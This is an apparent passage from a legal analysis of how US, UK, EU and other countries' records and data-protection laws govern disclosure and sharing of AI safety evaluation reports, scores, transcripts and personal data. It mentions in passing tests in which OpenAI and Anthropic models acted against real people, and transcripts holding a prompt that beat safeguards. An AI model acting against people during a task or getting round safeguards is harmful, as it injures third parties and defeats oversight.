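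The EU courts have already ruled on access to documents about testing an AI product. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, asked an EU research agency for its papers on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tested software meant to detect lies by travellers at borders. In 2021 the General Court let the agency withhold information about the companies' tools and methods, but not more general material on the ethics and legality of such technology. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest required more disclosure, and lost in 2023. A court that applied the same distinction to an AI evaluation would protect the design pages and safeguard details, and would look more favourably on a request for the institute's general conclusions.

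### Consulting the developer, a member state or AISI

The Commission's duty to consult third parties, which can be companies or foreign governments, helps the developer with its own documents. It helps little with a report that the AI Office wrote, which is not a third-party document, or with AISI's report, for which the third party is AISI. The American notice rules have the same gaps, and the developer would again depend on somebody choosing to tell it.

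Member states have a stronger position because they can ask the Commission not to disclose a document that came from them without their prior agreement. Governments once treated this as a veto, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that a member state has to justify its objection using the exceptions in the regulation. If France sends the AI Office a test report, it can object that disclosure would harm public security, but it cannot block disclosure without such a reason. Britain gave up this position when it left the EU.

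AISI can get a veto over release by classifying its report. Article 9 of the regulation covers "sensitive documents", which are documents, including those from third countries, classified as top secret, secret or confidential to protect essential interests such as public security or defence. The Commission needs the originator's consent to release these documents or even list them in its public register, and only officials entitled to see them may handle the request. Article 9 does not cover documents classified as "restricted", the EU's lowest level. A classified report therefore gets more protection in Brussels than in London, where officials must still find an exemption in the UK Act. The drawback, as usual with classification, is that fewer people at the AI Office could read the report.

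### Presumptions of confidentiality

The Commission normally has to examine each requested document and explain how releasing it would do harm. For some kinds of file, including those on state aid, mergers and cartels, EU courts let it skip this work and apply a general presumption that the whole file is confidential.

The reasoning in these cases is mainly about consistency. Special rules limit what even the parties to a merger or cartel investigation can see in the Commission's file, and those limits would be pointless if anyone could get the same papers with a records request. A requester can still argue that a particular document falls outside the presumption or that an overriding public interest requires its release, but this is hard to do without having read the document.

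A presumption of confidentiality would benefit AI developers because nobody would have to decide which paragraphs of an evaluation report to redact, and the developer would not have to prove that disclosing each one would cause harm. Two drug companies tried to establish this kind of protection for their own test reports.

### The drug companies' test reports

PTC Therapeutics submitted a clinical study report to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to support its application to sell the drug Translarna. A competitor requested the report, according to the law firm Fieldfisher. In a parallel case, MSD Animal Health wanted to keep toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine confidential. Both products were already approved. In November 2015 the EMA decided to release the reports with some redactions, and the companies sued to stop the release.

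They argued that reports of this kind should be presumed entirely confidential. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice, agreed in an opinion that surprised many observers, as Bore (2020) noted in *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*. The Court disagreed and dismissed both appeals in January 2020.

The Court's main reason was that a presumption exists for the institution's convenience. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the EMA could choose to examine the reports one by one, and it had done so. The companies could not force it to apply a presumption instead. The Court did not have to say whether the EMA could have applied one. This is one reason *We Can Only Presume* (2021), a case note on the judgment, describes this area of law as "shrouded in mist".

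Without a presumption, the companies had to show that disclosing particular passages would harm them. They had warned that rivals might misuse the data, but the Court said an unsubstantiated claim about a general risk of misuse was not enough. A company has to explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data so that judges can see how disclosure would hurt it. PTC had not told the EMA which passages would harm it if disclosed. Its later witness statements did not help, because the Court judges a release decision only on the information the agency had at the time.

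The companies also relied on the exception for decision-making. EU law gives the maker of a new drug a period in which others cannot use its data to get generic copies approved. The companies argued that disclosure during this period would disrupt later decisions about generics. The Court answered that those decisions would be separate from the one the reports had been written for, which was already closed.

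A developer's safety report is similar to a clinical study report in the ways that mattered to the Court. In both cases, a company tests its own product and gives a regulator a report that mixes commercially valuable methods with findings that affect the public, so the developer shouldn't assume that the whole report will stay secret. When it submits the report, it should mark the sensitive passages and explain how a rival could use each one. It also shouldn't rely on the decision-making exception once the model is on the market, even if the AI Office will soon have to consider the next version.

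The comparison is weaker for tests that the AI Office runs itself. PTC knew what was in its report, but a developer may not know what the AI Office's testers found, so it may be unable to say which passages would harm it if released. To protect such results, the developer would first need the AI Office to show it the draft.

### What Article 78 protects

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* adds a duty of confidentiality. The Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI products, the bodies that certify them, and anyone else involved in applying the Act must respect the confidentiality of information and data they obtain in their work. They must do so in a way that protects intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information.

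The confidentiality duty in Article 78 does not protect trade secrets in the situations listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade-secrets directive, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. It also does not affect the authorities' right to exchange information and issue warnings, so it would not stop the AI Office from disclosing that it had found a model on the market to be dangerous.

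Article 78 covers information "obtained" in the course of the authorities' work. Unlike Exemption 4, it does not say that the information must come from somebody else, so the Commission can argue that it obtains a score by running a test. No court has ruled on this. Even if the argument succeeds, somebody would still have to show that the score is confidential business information or that releasing it would harm another listed interest.

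The authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. Deletion may protect a developer better than any exception, since the access regulation covers only documents the Commission holds. A journalist who waits too long may therefore find that the raw data no longer exists.

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the Act for letting companies claim trade secrecy with little evidence. It argued that simply asserting confidentiality is often enough to delay a regulator, which may have to litigate before it can see the relevant material. A year later, the Commission adopted detailed enforcement rules that address part of the problem.

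### What developers send to the AI Office

Much of what the AI Office knows about the most advanced models comes through the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted access to their risk-management frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Signatories must also report how they have assessed and reduced each model's risks.

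Some of this information is more sensitive than a test score. In its framework, a developer has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. A competitor or an investor would learn a good deal from that date. The chapter says that these plans may change and that the AI Office will treat everything it receives under the chapter in accordance with Article 78.

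That promise does not create any new protection. It refers the developer back to Article 78, and the Code cannot override the access regulation, which is binding law. But a developer that has to explain why a passage is confidential can cite the promise as evidence that it sent the passage to the AI Office expecting it to be kept confidential.

The Code's other relevant chapter, the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), exposes less information to records requests. Under it, developers write technical documentation for each model and keep old versions for ten years after launch, but the AI Office gets only the parts it asks for. Until it asks, the documents are in the company's files and nobody can obtain them with a records request. A developer might therefore prefer answering a narrow question to volunteering the full set.

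### The 2026 enforcement rules

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, and can now order a developer to open a model for evaluation. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the computers that run the model. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation's purpose justifies it. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and they must agree to protect what they see in accordance with Article 78.

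It can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do. This protects the test's integrity but leaves the developer without its own copy of the questions and answers. The AI Office could then hold the only transcripts, and the developer could not identify in advance which passages would be harmful to disclose, as the Court expected PTC to do.

The rules also partly address the complaint that secrecy is too easy to claim. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each confidentiality claim, document by document, and to supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission decides that it may disclose something despite the company's claim, it must tell the company, which has one week to object. The Commission can then set a release date at least a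 week after notifying the company of its decision, which leaves just enough time to ask a court for an urgent order.

The developer under investigation can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. Usually only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts it has named in advance can read the unredacted papers, and they are not allowed to show them to the developer.

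The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 78 unchanged. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a company's own chatbot. Information that the office collects with its new powers over these systems may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. The office must also publish its decisions that a company has broken the rules, including the company's name and any penalty, with due regard for confidential information, so the journalist may not need to request them.

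### Whether Article 78 overrides the right of access

The Commission could refuse the journalist's request by arguing that Article 78 is a special rule that displaces the general right of access. EU courts have occasionally accepted such arguments. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2007)185* (2007) reports that by 2007 they had done so for the secret proceedings of the boards that select EU staff, but had not extended the reasoning to other confidentiality rules. It adds that a body's proceedings can be secret even if some of the documents it considers are not.

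The argument that Article 78 takes AI records out of the EU's access-to-documents regime looks weak. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2001/1049* notes that the right of access is in the EU's treaties as well as in the regulation. Article 78 requires authorities to protect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the access regulation. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the aim is trustful and constructive cooperation between authorities. Legislators could have written an exemption for AI records into the article if they had wanted one.

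In later cases about state aid and mergers, the Court of Justice reasoned that when neither of two laws has priority over the other, they should be applied so that each remains effective. This led it to adopt presumptions of confidentiality. The Commission has a good case for one covering its files in AI proceedings. The new rules do not let even the investigated developer's own staff read the whole file, so it would be odd if a competitor could get it with a records request.

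The case for a general presumption of confidentiality is weaker for evaluations outside such proceedings. The Commission can test a model without opening proceedings that may lead to a fine, and the rules on access to the file apply only once it has opened them. A strict duty of secrecy does not create a presumption by itself. According to a guide by the European Ombudsman, the European Central Bank supervises banks under tight confidentiality rules but cannot use a general presumption for this work, and must justify each refusal from the content of the documents.

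The journalist's chances may depend on why the AI Office has AISI's report. If the report is in the file of an open case against the developer, the Commission will probably refuse to release any of it. If AISI sent the report as part of ordinary cooperation, officials should go through it page by page. They would withhold the prompt and the design details but would have to think harder about the scores and conclusions. Either way, Article 78 would support a refusal, but the Commission would still need to rely on one of the exceptions in the access regulation.

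### Sending confidential results to AISI or CAISI

Article 78 allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" only if they have agreed confidentiality arrangements that guarantee an adequate level of protection. The exchange must also be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements.

AISI and CAISI are probably not regulatory authorities, since neither fits the ordinary meaning of the words. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 think-tank brief, found that the EU AI Office was the only institute in the network with regulatory powers. AISI and CAISI test models because developers let them, and NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency.

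The Commission could argue for a broader reading. The AI Act does not define the term, and the condition is meant to ensure that secrets go only to official bodies that will keep them confidential. An institute that tests models for its government has more use for the information than most regulators do. But a developer that objected to the transfer could rely on the plain text, and a cautious official might not want to be the first to test the broader reading.

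The confidentiality arrangement is a separate requirement. The founding statement of the international network of institutes would hardly be enough, since it does not guarantee that anyone will keep shared information secret. The EU has made suitable arrangements in other fields. Under a 2017 commitment, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration can share inspection reports containing trade secrets with the Commission and the European Medicines Agency. That arrangement could be a model for AI, though both sides of it are plainly regulators.

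Negotiators would also have to decide what "adequate" means when the recipient has its own public-records law. Britain could make a fairly strong promise of confidentiality, because section 27(2) of the UK Act covers confidential information from international organisations. CAISI could promise less, because Exemption 4 would protect a developer's trade secrets sent from Brussels, but CAISI might struggle to withhold an unclassified warning about pathogens, which is not obviously commercial. The Commission would be wise to ask about this before sending anything, since it could not retrieve a report that CAISI had been forced to release.

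The condition applies only to confidential information, so the AI Office can discuss published results and general testing methods with anyone. The developer's consent should remove most of the difficulty of sharing its own secrets, but it would not be enough for information that is confidential for security reasons, because the developer cannot waive that protection.

Article 78 does not stop AISI from sending its report to the EU, and AISI needs no EU arrangement to do so. Under the Code of Practice, developers should also take account of information from the institutes' network when they look for risks. But AISI should be careful about how the AI Office will use the report. Under the 2026 enforcement rules, people who voluntarily supply documents for a case agree that the investigated developer may get access to them. If AISI's report compared two companies' models, one company's outside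 lawyers might read about the other's models. AISI could argue that it is one of the "other competent authorities" whose correspondence the rules exclude from the file, but the rules do not define that phrase either.

### Copies held by national authorities

Regulation 1049/2001 covers EU institutions, not national governments. If the AI Office passes information to an authority in Germany or Spain, that authority answers requests under its own country's access law. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make such transfers more common. The AI Office must forward reports of serious incidents involving certain high-risk systems to the authority in the country where the provider or its representative is based. It must also tell the relevant national authorities what its outside experts learn while monitoring the AI systems it supervises.

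Article 78 also binds national authorities. When one of them receives a request for a Commission document, it must consult the Commission unless it is clear whether the document should be released. It can also refer the request to the Commission. If it keeps the request, it makes the decision itself, but it must try not to undermine the EU access-to-documents regulation. Some member states also have AI institutes that run their own tests, and the regulation covers those results only if a copy goes to an EU institution.

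## Personal data in evaluation records

Evaluation files often contain information about individuals, such as test volunteers and staff. Data-protection law limits what an institute can send to a partner government and lets officials redact personal details when someone requests the records. British and EU law define personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being, so a developer can't use these rules to protect information about the company.

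### Where people appear in the files

Studies of whether AI helps novices do dangerous things probably produce the most personal data. AISI runs them much like randomised trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates as participants, according to Ilott and Leung. These studies are likely to leave consent forms, payment details and a log of everything each participant typed, including any progress with a pathogen, which few students would want a future employer to see.

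The names of testers and the developer's staff appear in emails and reports. If the testers use real chatbot conversations as test material, the files may also contain details of users' medical problems or political opinions. The EU institutions may process such especially sensitive data only on certain listed grounds, such as explicit consent.

Models also sometimes reproduce names, addresses and phone numbers from their training data. If a model does badly on a test of how easily this happens, the transcripts will be full of personal data, and the testers cannot realistically ask everyone concerned for permission. Hacking tests can also involve outsiders. The transcripts of the tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real people may well identify those people.

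### Sending personal data to a partner government

AISI must follow the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), while institutes run by EU member states follow the EU version. The AI Office follows a separate law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which courts interpret in line with the GDPR. All three laws allow transfers abroad by broadly the same routes, and both emailing files to a foreign colleague and giving them a login to those files count as transfers.

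The easiest route is an adequacy decision, a finding that the other country protects personal data well enough. The European Commission renewed its two decisions for Britain on 19 December 2025, according to ICO's *The UK GDPR*. They run until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, as EUbusiness reported. Britain also lets personal data flow freely to the EU, so AISI and the AI Office can exchange transcripts without a special data-protection agreement. (Article 78 of the AI Act still restricts what the AI Office can share.)

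Before renewing the decisions, the Commission had to consider Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which changed the standard for sending data onward to other countries. Since 5 February 2026, those countries' protection has had to be "not materially lower than" Britain's, rather than essentially equivalent to it, according to DLA Piper's *UK commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026). Hunton's *European Commission renews UK data adequacy decisions* reports that the Commission found British law as a whole still gives protection essentially equivalent to the EU's.

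The EU's adequacy decision for the United States does not help CAISI because it covers the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which government agencies cannot join. American companies join by certifying that they follow certain privacy rules, and more than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). The framework could still matter if the AI Office wanted to send transcripts to an American developer so that the developer could fix a flaw.

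The framework is in force but faces two challenges. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, lost a case against it in the General Court in September 2025 and has appealed. Then the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework, without cause. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, made up of EU privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to review the framework because the framework explicitly refers to the agency's independence. The privacy group noyb thinks the damage is severe (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*), but Duball reports that EU and US officials see no threat to the framework. A Commission official added that the ruling does not affect other ways of sending data.

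CAISI would need one of those other ways. Public bodies can sign a binding agreement that protects the data, or use a non-binding administrative arrangement if it gives individuals enforceable rights and a data-protection regulator approves it. European financial regulators have had such an arrangement with foreign counterparts since 2019, so AI institutes would have a model to follow. A standard contract is also possible, though a US agency might not want to sign one that lets foreigners sue it. AISI would also have to assess whether the data would be safe enough in the United States. The 2025 act requires it to do this on a "reasonable and proportionate" basis and to document the result, according to Kennedys' *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

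The last route is a set of narrow exceptions, including ones for consent and for important reasons of public interest. Public authorities cannot rely on consent when they exercise public powers, so a signed consent form from each student might not be enough for AISI, although AISI could argue that a voluntary study doesn't involve public powers.

The exceptions suit an urgent warning better than a routine exchange. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines limit large-scale, systematic transfers. According to Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*, a group representing "accidental" US citizens wants the Board to confirm that these limits still apply when governments automatically exchange tax information. Sending CAISI every transcript each month would closely resemble that kind of exchange.

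CAISI faces fewer restrictions when it sends records to London. The US Privacy Act of 1974 limits when an agency can disclose records that it retrieves by a person's name or identifying number. But the Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it allows disclosure for "routine uses" that the agency has announced in advance.

The AI Office cannot freely share personal data, even within the EU. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires a national authority that requests personal data to show that it needs the data for a public task or for a specific purpose in the public interest. If the AI Office sends the data on its own initiative, it must show that doing so is necessary and proportionate.

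### Transcripts sent without the key to names

An institute can avoid some of these problems by replacing each participant's name with a code and keeping the key to itself. Lawyers call the result pseudonymised data. The main issue in a dispute about a failed Spanish bank was whether such data is still personal data in the recipient's hands.

In 2017 the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, wrote off the investments of Banco Popular's shareholders and some of its creditors. It later invited them to comment on whether they should get compensation. They proved their identity in one step and commented in another. Software gave each comment a random code. The board sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte but kept the information linking codes to names. Several people complained that the board had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

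In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the comments were still personal data for the board, which had the key. They might not be for Deloitte, provided it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking other information. A method of identification does not count if the law forbids it or it would take disproportionate effort. The court rejected the argument of the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, that the comments were personal data for everyone because a key existed.

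The complainants still had a good point. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on what the board itself knew when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

Suppose that the AI Office has 60 students use a model to plan a laboratory procedure, and sends CAISI the numbered transcripts without the key that links numbers to names. The transcripts are still personal data for the AI Office, so it should have told the students at the start that CAISI might receive them. For CAISI, they are probably not personal data if the numbers are the only link to the students. But people tell chatbots about themselves, and a student who mentions a university, a part-time job and a supervisor's name would be fairly easy to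 find online. The AI Office would have to remove those remarks too.

The developer could be a riskier recipient than CAISI. If the students used accounts in their own names, the company could match the transcripts to its logs.

The testers' comments need similar treatment. The Court held that an opinion is necessarily linked to the person who holds it. It cited an earlier case in which an examiner's comments on an exam script related to both the candidate and the examiner. A note that participant 17 "nearly worked it out" is therefore information about both the participant and the tester.

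The AI Office should also consider who might see the transcripts after CAISI. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that data count as personal in a later transfer if the new recipients may have reasonable means of identifying someone. CAISI might be unable to identify the students, but their classmates might recognise them if CAISI had to release the transcripts under FOIA.

The ruling suggests that transfer rules do not apply if neither CAISI nor anyone it might pass the transcripts to could identify the students. But Deloitte's location was not at issue, and the Court did not rule on exports to a foreign government. A cautious institute would remove the names and still arrange a lawful transfer route. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) pointed out that recipients also have to assess for themselves whether they can identify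 anyone. British courts can consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

EU legislators may still change the rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, in a bill separate from the AI Act amendments adopted in 2026. In October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not settled its position.

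### Redacting names when someone requests the records

EU law is the strictest about disclosing names. Article 4(1)(b) of Regulation 1049/2001 protects an individual's privacy and integrity, particularly in accordance with data-protection law. The leading case on this provision involved a company that wanted to sell German beer to British pubs.

Bavarian Lager, an importer of German beer, had complained about a British rule that made it hard to sell its beer to pubs. It later asked for the minutes of a 1996 meeting between Commission officials, British officials and a brewers' association. The Commission released them without the names of five participants, because two had objected and it could not reach the other three. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the redactions in *European Commission v The Bavarian Lager Co. Ltd* (2010). Requesters normally don't have to give reasons,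 but the company had to show why it needed the names because they were personal data, and it had not done so.

The current EU rule is at least as demanding. A requester must show that having the personal data is necessary for a specific purpose in the public interest. If there is reason to think disclosure might harm the legitimate interests of the person the data describes, the institution must also weigh the competing interests and show that release is proportionate.

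Bavarian Lager received the rest of the minutes, including opinions participants had expressed in their professional roles. The AI Office could similarly remove a tester's name from a report, but the privacy exception would seldom justify removing the tester's conclusion that the safeguards were weak.

Section 40 of the UK Act exempts personal data about someone other than the requester if release would breach data-protection principles. Officials usually ask whether there is a legitimate interest in disclosure, whether disclosure is necessary to meet that interest, and whether the individual's interests outweigh it. They are more likely to release the name of AISI's director than that of a junior tester. The Act's ordinary public-interest test does not apply to this ground because data-protection law already includes this weighing.

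FOIA's Exemption 6 covers "personnel and medical files and similar files" whose release would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". Courts read "similar files" broadly and weigh the person's privacy against what disclosure would reveal about the government's conduct. The exemption also protects foreigners. In 1991 the Supreme Court let the State Department withhold the names of Haitians it had interviewed after the United States returned them to Haiti.

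An earlier Supreme Court case, *Department of the Air Force v. Rose* (1976), is a good guide to coded transcripts. Student editors of a law review had asked for summaries of honour-code cases at the Air Force Academy. The Court held that Exemption 6 did not justify withholding all the summaries, and that a judge should check whether removing identifying details would protect the cadets enough. Some former classmates might still recognise a cadet, but a mere possibility of harm to privacy did not justify withholding the summaries. A court would probably rule the same way if CAISI tried to withhold every transcript from a study of novices because a friend might recognise a participant.

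American testers generally have less privacy than European ones, because the names and job titles of most federal civilian employees are public. The National Security Agency can withhold its employees' names under a separate statute, so a joint report by the NSA and CAISI might name only the CAISI staff.

### Scores and transcripts

These rules should rarely stop an institute from sharing scores. A model's success rate on hacking challenges is information about the model, and an average for 60 students identifies none of them. Even small counts are often safe to release. In 2011 the High Court in London upheld an order for the Department of Health to release detailed abortion statistics, including very low counts, because the public could not identify the women from them. An institute would need more care with a table listing each student's score, university and degree course.

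Transcripts take more work because somebody has to check thousands of messages for personal data, even though most of what a model writes during an automated hacking test concerns computers. Software can find phone numbers and email addresses, but it is more likely to miss a remark that identifies somebody by their circumstances. British officials cannot count time spent on redaction towards the cost limit for answering a request, although they can refuse a request that would impose a grossly excessive burden.

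Data-protection law restricts sharing most for studies with human participants. An institute that wants to share the transcripts should tell participants before the study, keep the key that identifies them separate from the transcripts, and arrange a transfer route with the partner. These steps are much harder afterwards, when some participants may be impossible to reach. Sending a summary instead avoids most of this work, though developers also have commercial reasons to prefer summaries.

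When the institute tests whether a model leaks personal data, it can usually remove the data and keep the finding. CAISI needs to know that the model revealed a stranger's home address and what kind of prompt caused it, but not the address itself.

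## One report followed through each country's law

The journalist has asked CAISI, the Cabinet Office and the European Commission for the same AISI report. The table gives the exemption that officials would most likely use for each layer of the report, and whether they would then have to apply a public-interest test. It assumes that the report is unclassified and the model has not launched yet. The entries are predictions based on the texts of the laws and on rulings about comparable records, such as hearing-aid tests and drug trials, and not on any decision about an AI evaluation report.

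| Layer | United States (CAISI) | United Kingdom (Cabinet Office) | European Union (Commission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's design and safeguard documents | Exemption 4; no test | Section 41; no test in the Act, but one in the law of confidence | Commercial interests; test applies |
| Scores and transcripts | Exemption 4, if commercial; no test | Section 43(2); test applies | Commercial interests; test applies |
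| AISI's finding that the model could break into a company's network | None that clearly fits | Section 24; test applies | Public security; no test |
| Emails about the promised fix | Exemption 4 for commercial details; no test | Section 41 for the developer's messages, section 36 for AISI's; test applies to section 36 | Commercial interests; test applies |
| Who can challenge the decision on any layer | The requester or the developer, in court | The requester, through the Commissioner; the developer, only by judicial review | The requester, in the General Court or through the Ombudsman; the developer, in the General Court |

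The laws differ most in how they treat AISI's finding about the network. The Commission must refuse to release it if it can show a real risk to public security, while the Cabinet Office would have to weigh the public interest. CAISI may have no exemption unless an American official with the authority to classify the report does so after the request arrives.

The prompt that beat the safeguards is in the transcripts, but officials would treat it separately. British and EU law have exemptions that fit it. FOIA has no general exemption for information that is dangerous but unclassified, so CAISI would have to argue that a flaw in a product is commercial information, or have the prompt classified. The US Navy tried to use an exemption for personnel rules to withhold maps showing how far its stored explosives could do damage, but the Supreme Court rejected that use in 2011.

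The three governments would apply different tests to the emails. If the developer launched the model without the promised fix, the public interest in disclosure would become much stronger. British and EU officials could take this into account, but CAISI could not, because Exemption 4 has no public-interest test. CAISI would have to decide whether a promise to repair a safeguard is commercial information at all.

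The developer has the least control in Britain, although the report was written there. In the United States and the EU, if it finds out about a release in time, it can sue to stop it, as Chrysler and PTC Therapeutics did.

### Eight more governments

Suppose AISI also sent the report to the seven other governments on UK AISI's list of network members. The table below adds India, which also has an institute but is not on the list.

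| Country | Public-records law | Companies' secrets | Information from foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Access to Information Act | Section 20, which does not cover the government's own product tests | Section 13: officials must refuse if they received it in confidence |
| Australia | Freedom of Information Act 1982 | Section 47 | Section 33(b): officials may refuse if they received it in confidence |
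| Japan | Separate acts for ministries and for incorporated administrative agencies | Article 5, item 2 of both acts | Exempt if release might damage trust with another country |
| South Korea | Official Information Disclosure Act | Article 9(1), item 7 | No specific exemption; item 2 covers serious harm to diplomatic relations and other major national interests |
| France | Code on relations between the public and the administration | Article L311-6 | No specific exemption; Article L311-5 covers harm to foreign policy |
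| India | Right to Information Act 2005 | Section 8(1)(d) | Section 8(1)(f), if received in confidence |
| Kenya | Access to Information Act 2016 | Section 6(1)(e) | Section 6(2), if it has implications for national security |
| Singapore | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Canada has the strictest rule. Under its *Access to Information Act* (1985), officials "shall refuse" to disclose information obtained in confidence from a foreign government or one of its institutions. They don't have to show harm or weigh the public interest before refusing. They may release the information only if that government consents or makes it public.

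*Section 13* (2008), an archived guide for investigators from the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada, explains how officials can show that a report was received in confidence. The sender can expressly ask for confidentiality, or the two governments can use a formal channel that both understand to be confidential. The contents of the report do not have to be secret. Officials can also argue that confidentiality was implied, but the office would have "great difficulty" accepting this as the only ground if nobody had classified the report or handled it securely. AISI should therefore ask for confidentiality in writing.

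Canada treats its own institute's results very differently. Section 20 protects a company's trade secrets and confidential technical information, but officials may not use it to withhold the results of product testing done by or for a Canadian government institution, unless the government did the testing for an outside client for a fee. The statute settles roughly the same question that the hearing-aid case settled in the United States.

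If the Canadian institute tested a commercial model for its own purposes, a requester could argue that section 20 cannot protect the score. The institute could reply that an unreleased model is not yet a product, or that it was only doing preliminary testing to develop its methods, which the Act does not count. It could also invoke other exemptions, such as those for test procedures and for harm to international affairs. Even so, a hacking score produced by staff in Canada is much more exposed than one received in confidence from London, which is secret by law.

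The institute is part of the federal industry department and works with the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* The Act covers the department and the council. CIFAR is a charity, so records that only CIFAR holds probably can't be requested under the Act.

Australia's exemption for foreign confidences has no public-interest test either. Officials may still release an exempt document if no other law forbids it, according to *Part 5 exemptions*, guidance from the Australian information commissioner's office (OAIC). The exemption depends on whether both sides understood the communication to be confidential when it took place, and an informal understanding is enough. It still applies if the information later stops being confidential, and it can cover an Australian reply that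 repeats what AISI said in confidence. Canada's section 13 does not cover what Canadian officials send abroad, so to withhold it they must use a discretionary exemption and show that release would do harm.

Australia exempts trade secrets and any other information that would lose some or all of its commercial value if disclosed. According to the OAIC, criticism or embarrassment is not enough, and out-of-date information may have no commercial value left. A developer could probably use this exemption to protect its design documents. Protecting a poor safety score would be harder, though the developer could point out that the OAIC's guidance counts a lower share price as possible evidence of lost value. A bill introduced in September 2025 to amend the Australian Act is not proceeding, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* (2025).

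Japan's rules suit voluntary testing well. They protect information a company gave the government voluntarily on condition of secrecy, if companies normally keep such information private or the condition was otherwise reasonable. The company does not have to show competitive harm. But officials must release company information when necessary to protect people's lives, health, livelihoods or property. A developer could therefore lose protection for the finding it would probably most want to keep secret, that its model endangers people.

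The protection for AISI's report could vary a little depending on which Japanese government body holds it. Japan set up its own institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is covered by the public-records act for incorporated agencies. If a ministry withholds a record to protect trust with another country, judges ask only whether the minister had reasonable grounds. The act for agencies does not tell judges to defer in this way.

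South Korea also protects business secrets unless disclosure is necessary to protect people from harm caused by a company's activities. If an agency decides to release information over a company's objection, it must wait at least 30 days, which gives the company time to go to court. Under the EU's enforcement rules for AI cases, the wait can be as short as a week.

France protects business secrecy, including manufacturing processes and commercial strategy, without a public-interest test. To withhold AISI's report, officials would need an argument based on foreign policy or public security. France's institute is a partnership of existing state bodies, so a requester would apply to whichever of them held the report.

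India protects information received in confidence from a foreign government, but officials may release it if the public interest outweighs the harm. They may release commercial secrets on the same basis, though secrets covered by another law get some extra protection. In Kenya, the courts weigh the public interest against the harm. Kenya's exemption for foreign-government information applies only to information that bears on national security, so it should cover AISI's finding about the company network but probably not a coding score.

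Singapore has no general public-records law, so the journalist would have no legal right to the report. Its Official Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to pass on confidential government information without authority. The government repurposed the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre, as its AI safety institute.

### Whether the most open recipient decides the matter

One release can make a report public everywhere, so a shared report may be only as safe as the most open recipient's law. After Sweden joined the EU in 1995, the Swedish journalists' union ran something close to an experiment on this. It asked 46 Swedish authorities for 20 documents about the creation of Europol, the EU's police agency, and then asked the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, for the same 20. The Swedish authorities released 18, with some deletions. The Council released two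 and later two more, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-174/95* (1998).

The Council achieved very little by withholding the documents, since the journalists already had most of them. But the Court of First Instance's *Svenska Journalistförbundet v Council of the European Union* (1998) records that the Swedish justice ministry refused to release two documents because they concerned the negotiating positions of the Dutch and German governments. Sweden's government was very open, but it still protected other governments' confidences. AISI's whole report would be such a confidence, so the Swedish result is better evidence about papers that governments write together than about a report that one government sends to another.

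The sender's own copy may be the one most at risk of release. If AISI sends its report in confidence to Canada and Australia, Canadian officials must refuse to release it, and Australian officials may refuse without applying a balancing test. To withhold the same pages, the Cabinet Office needs a different exemption because AISI wrote them, and for most of them it must apply a public-interest test. Similarly, if CAISI shares an unclassified score that it calculated itself, it may have no exemption for its own copy, while AISI can protect the copy it receives as a foreign confidence.

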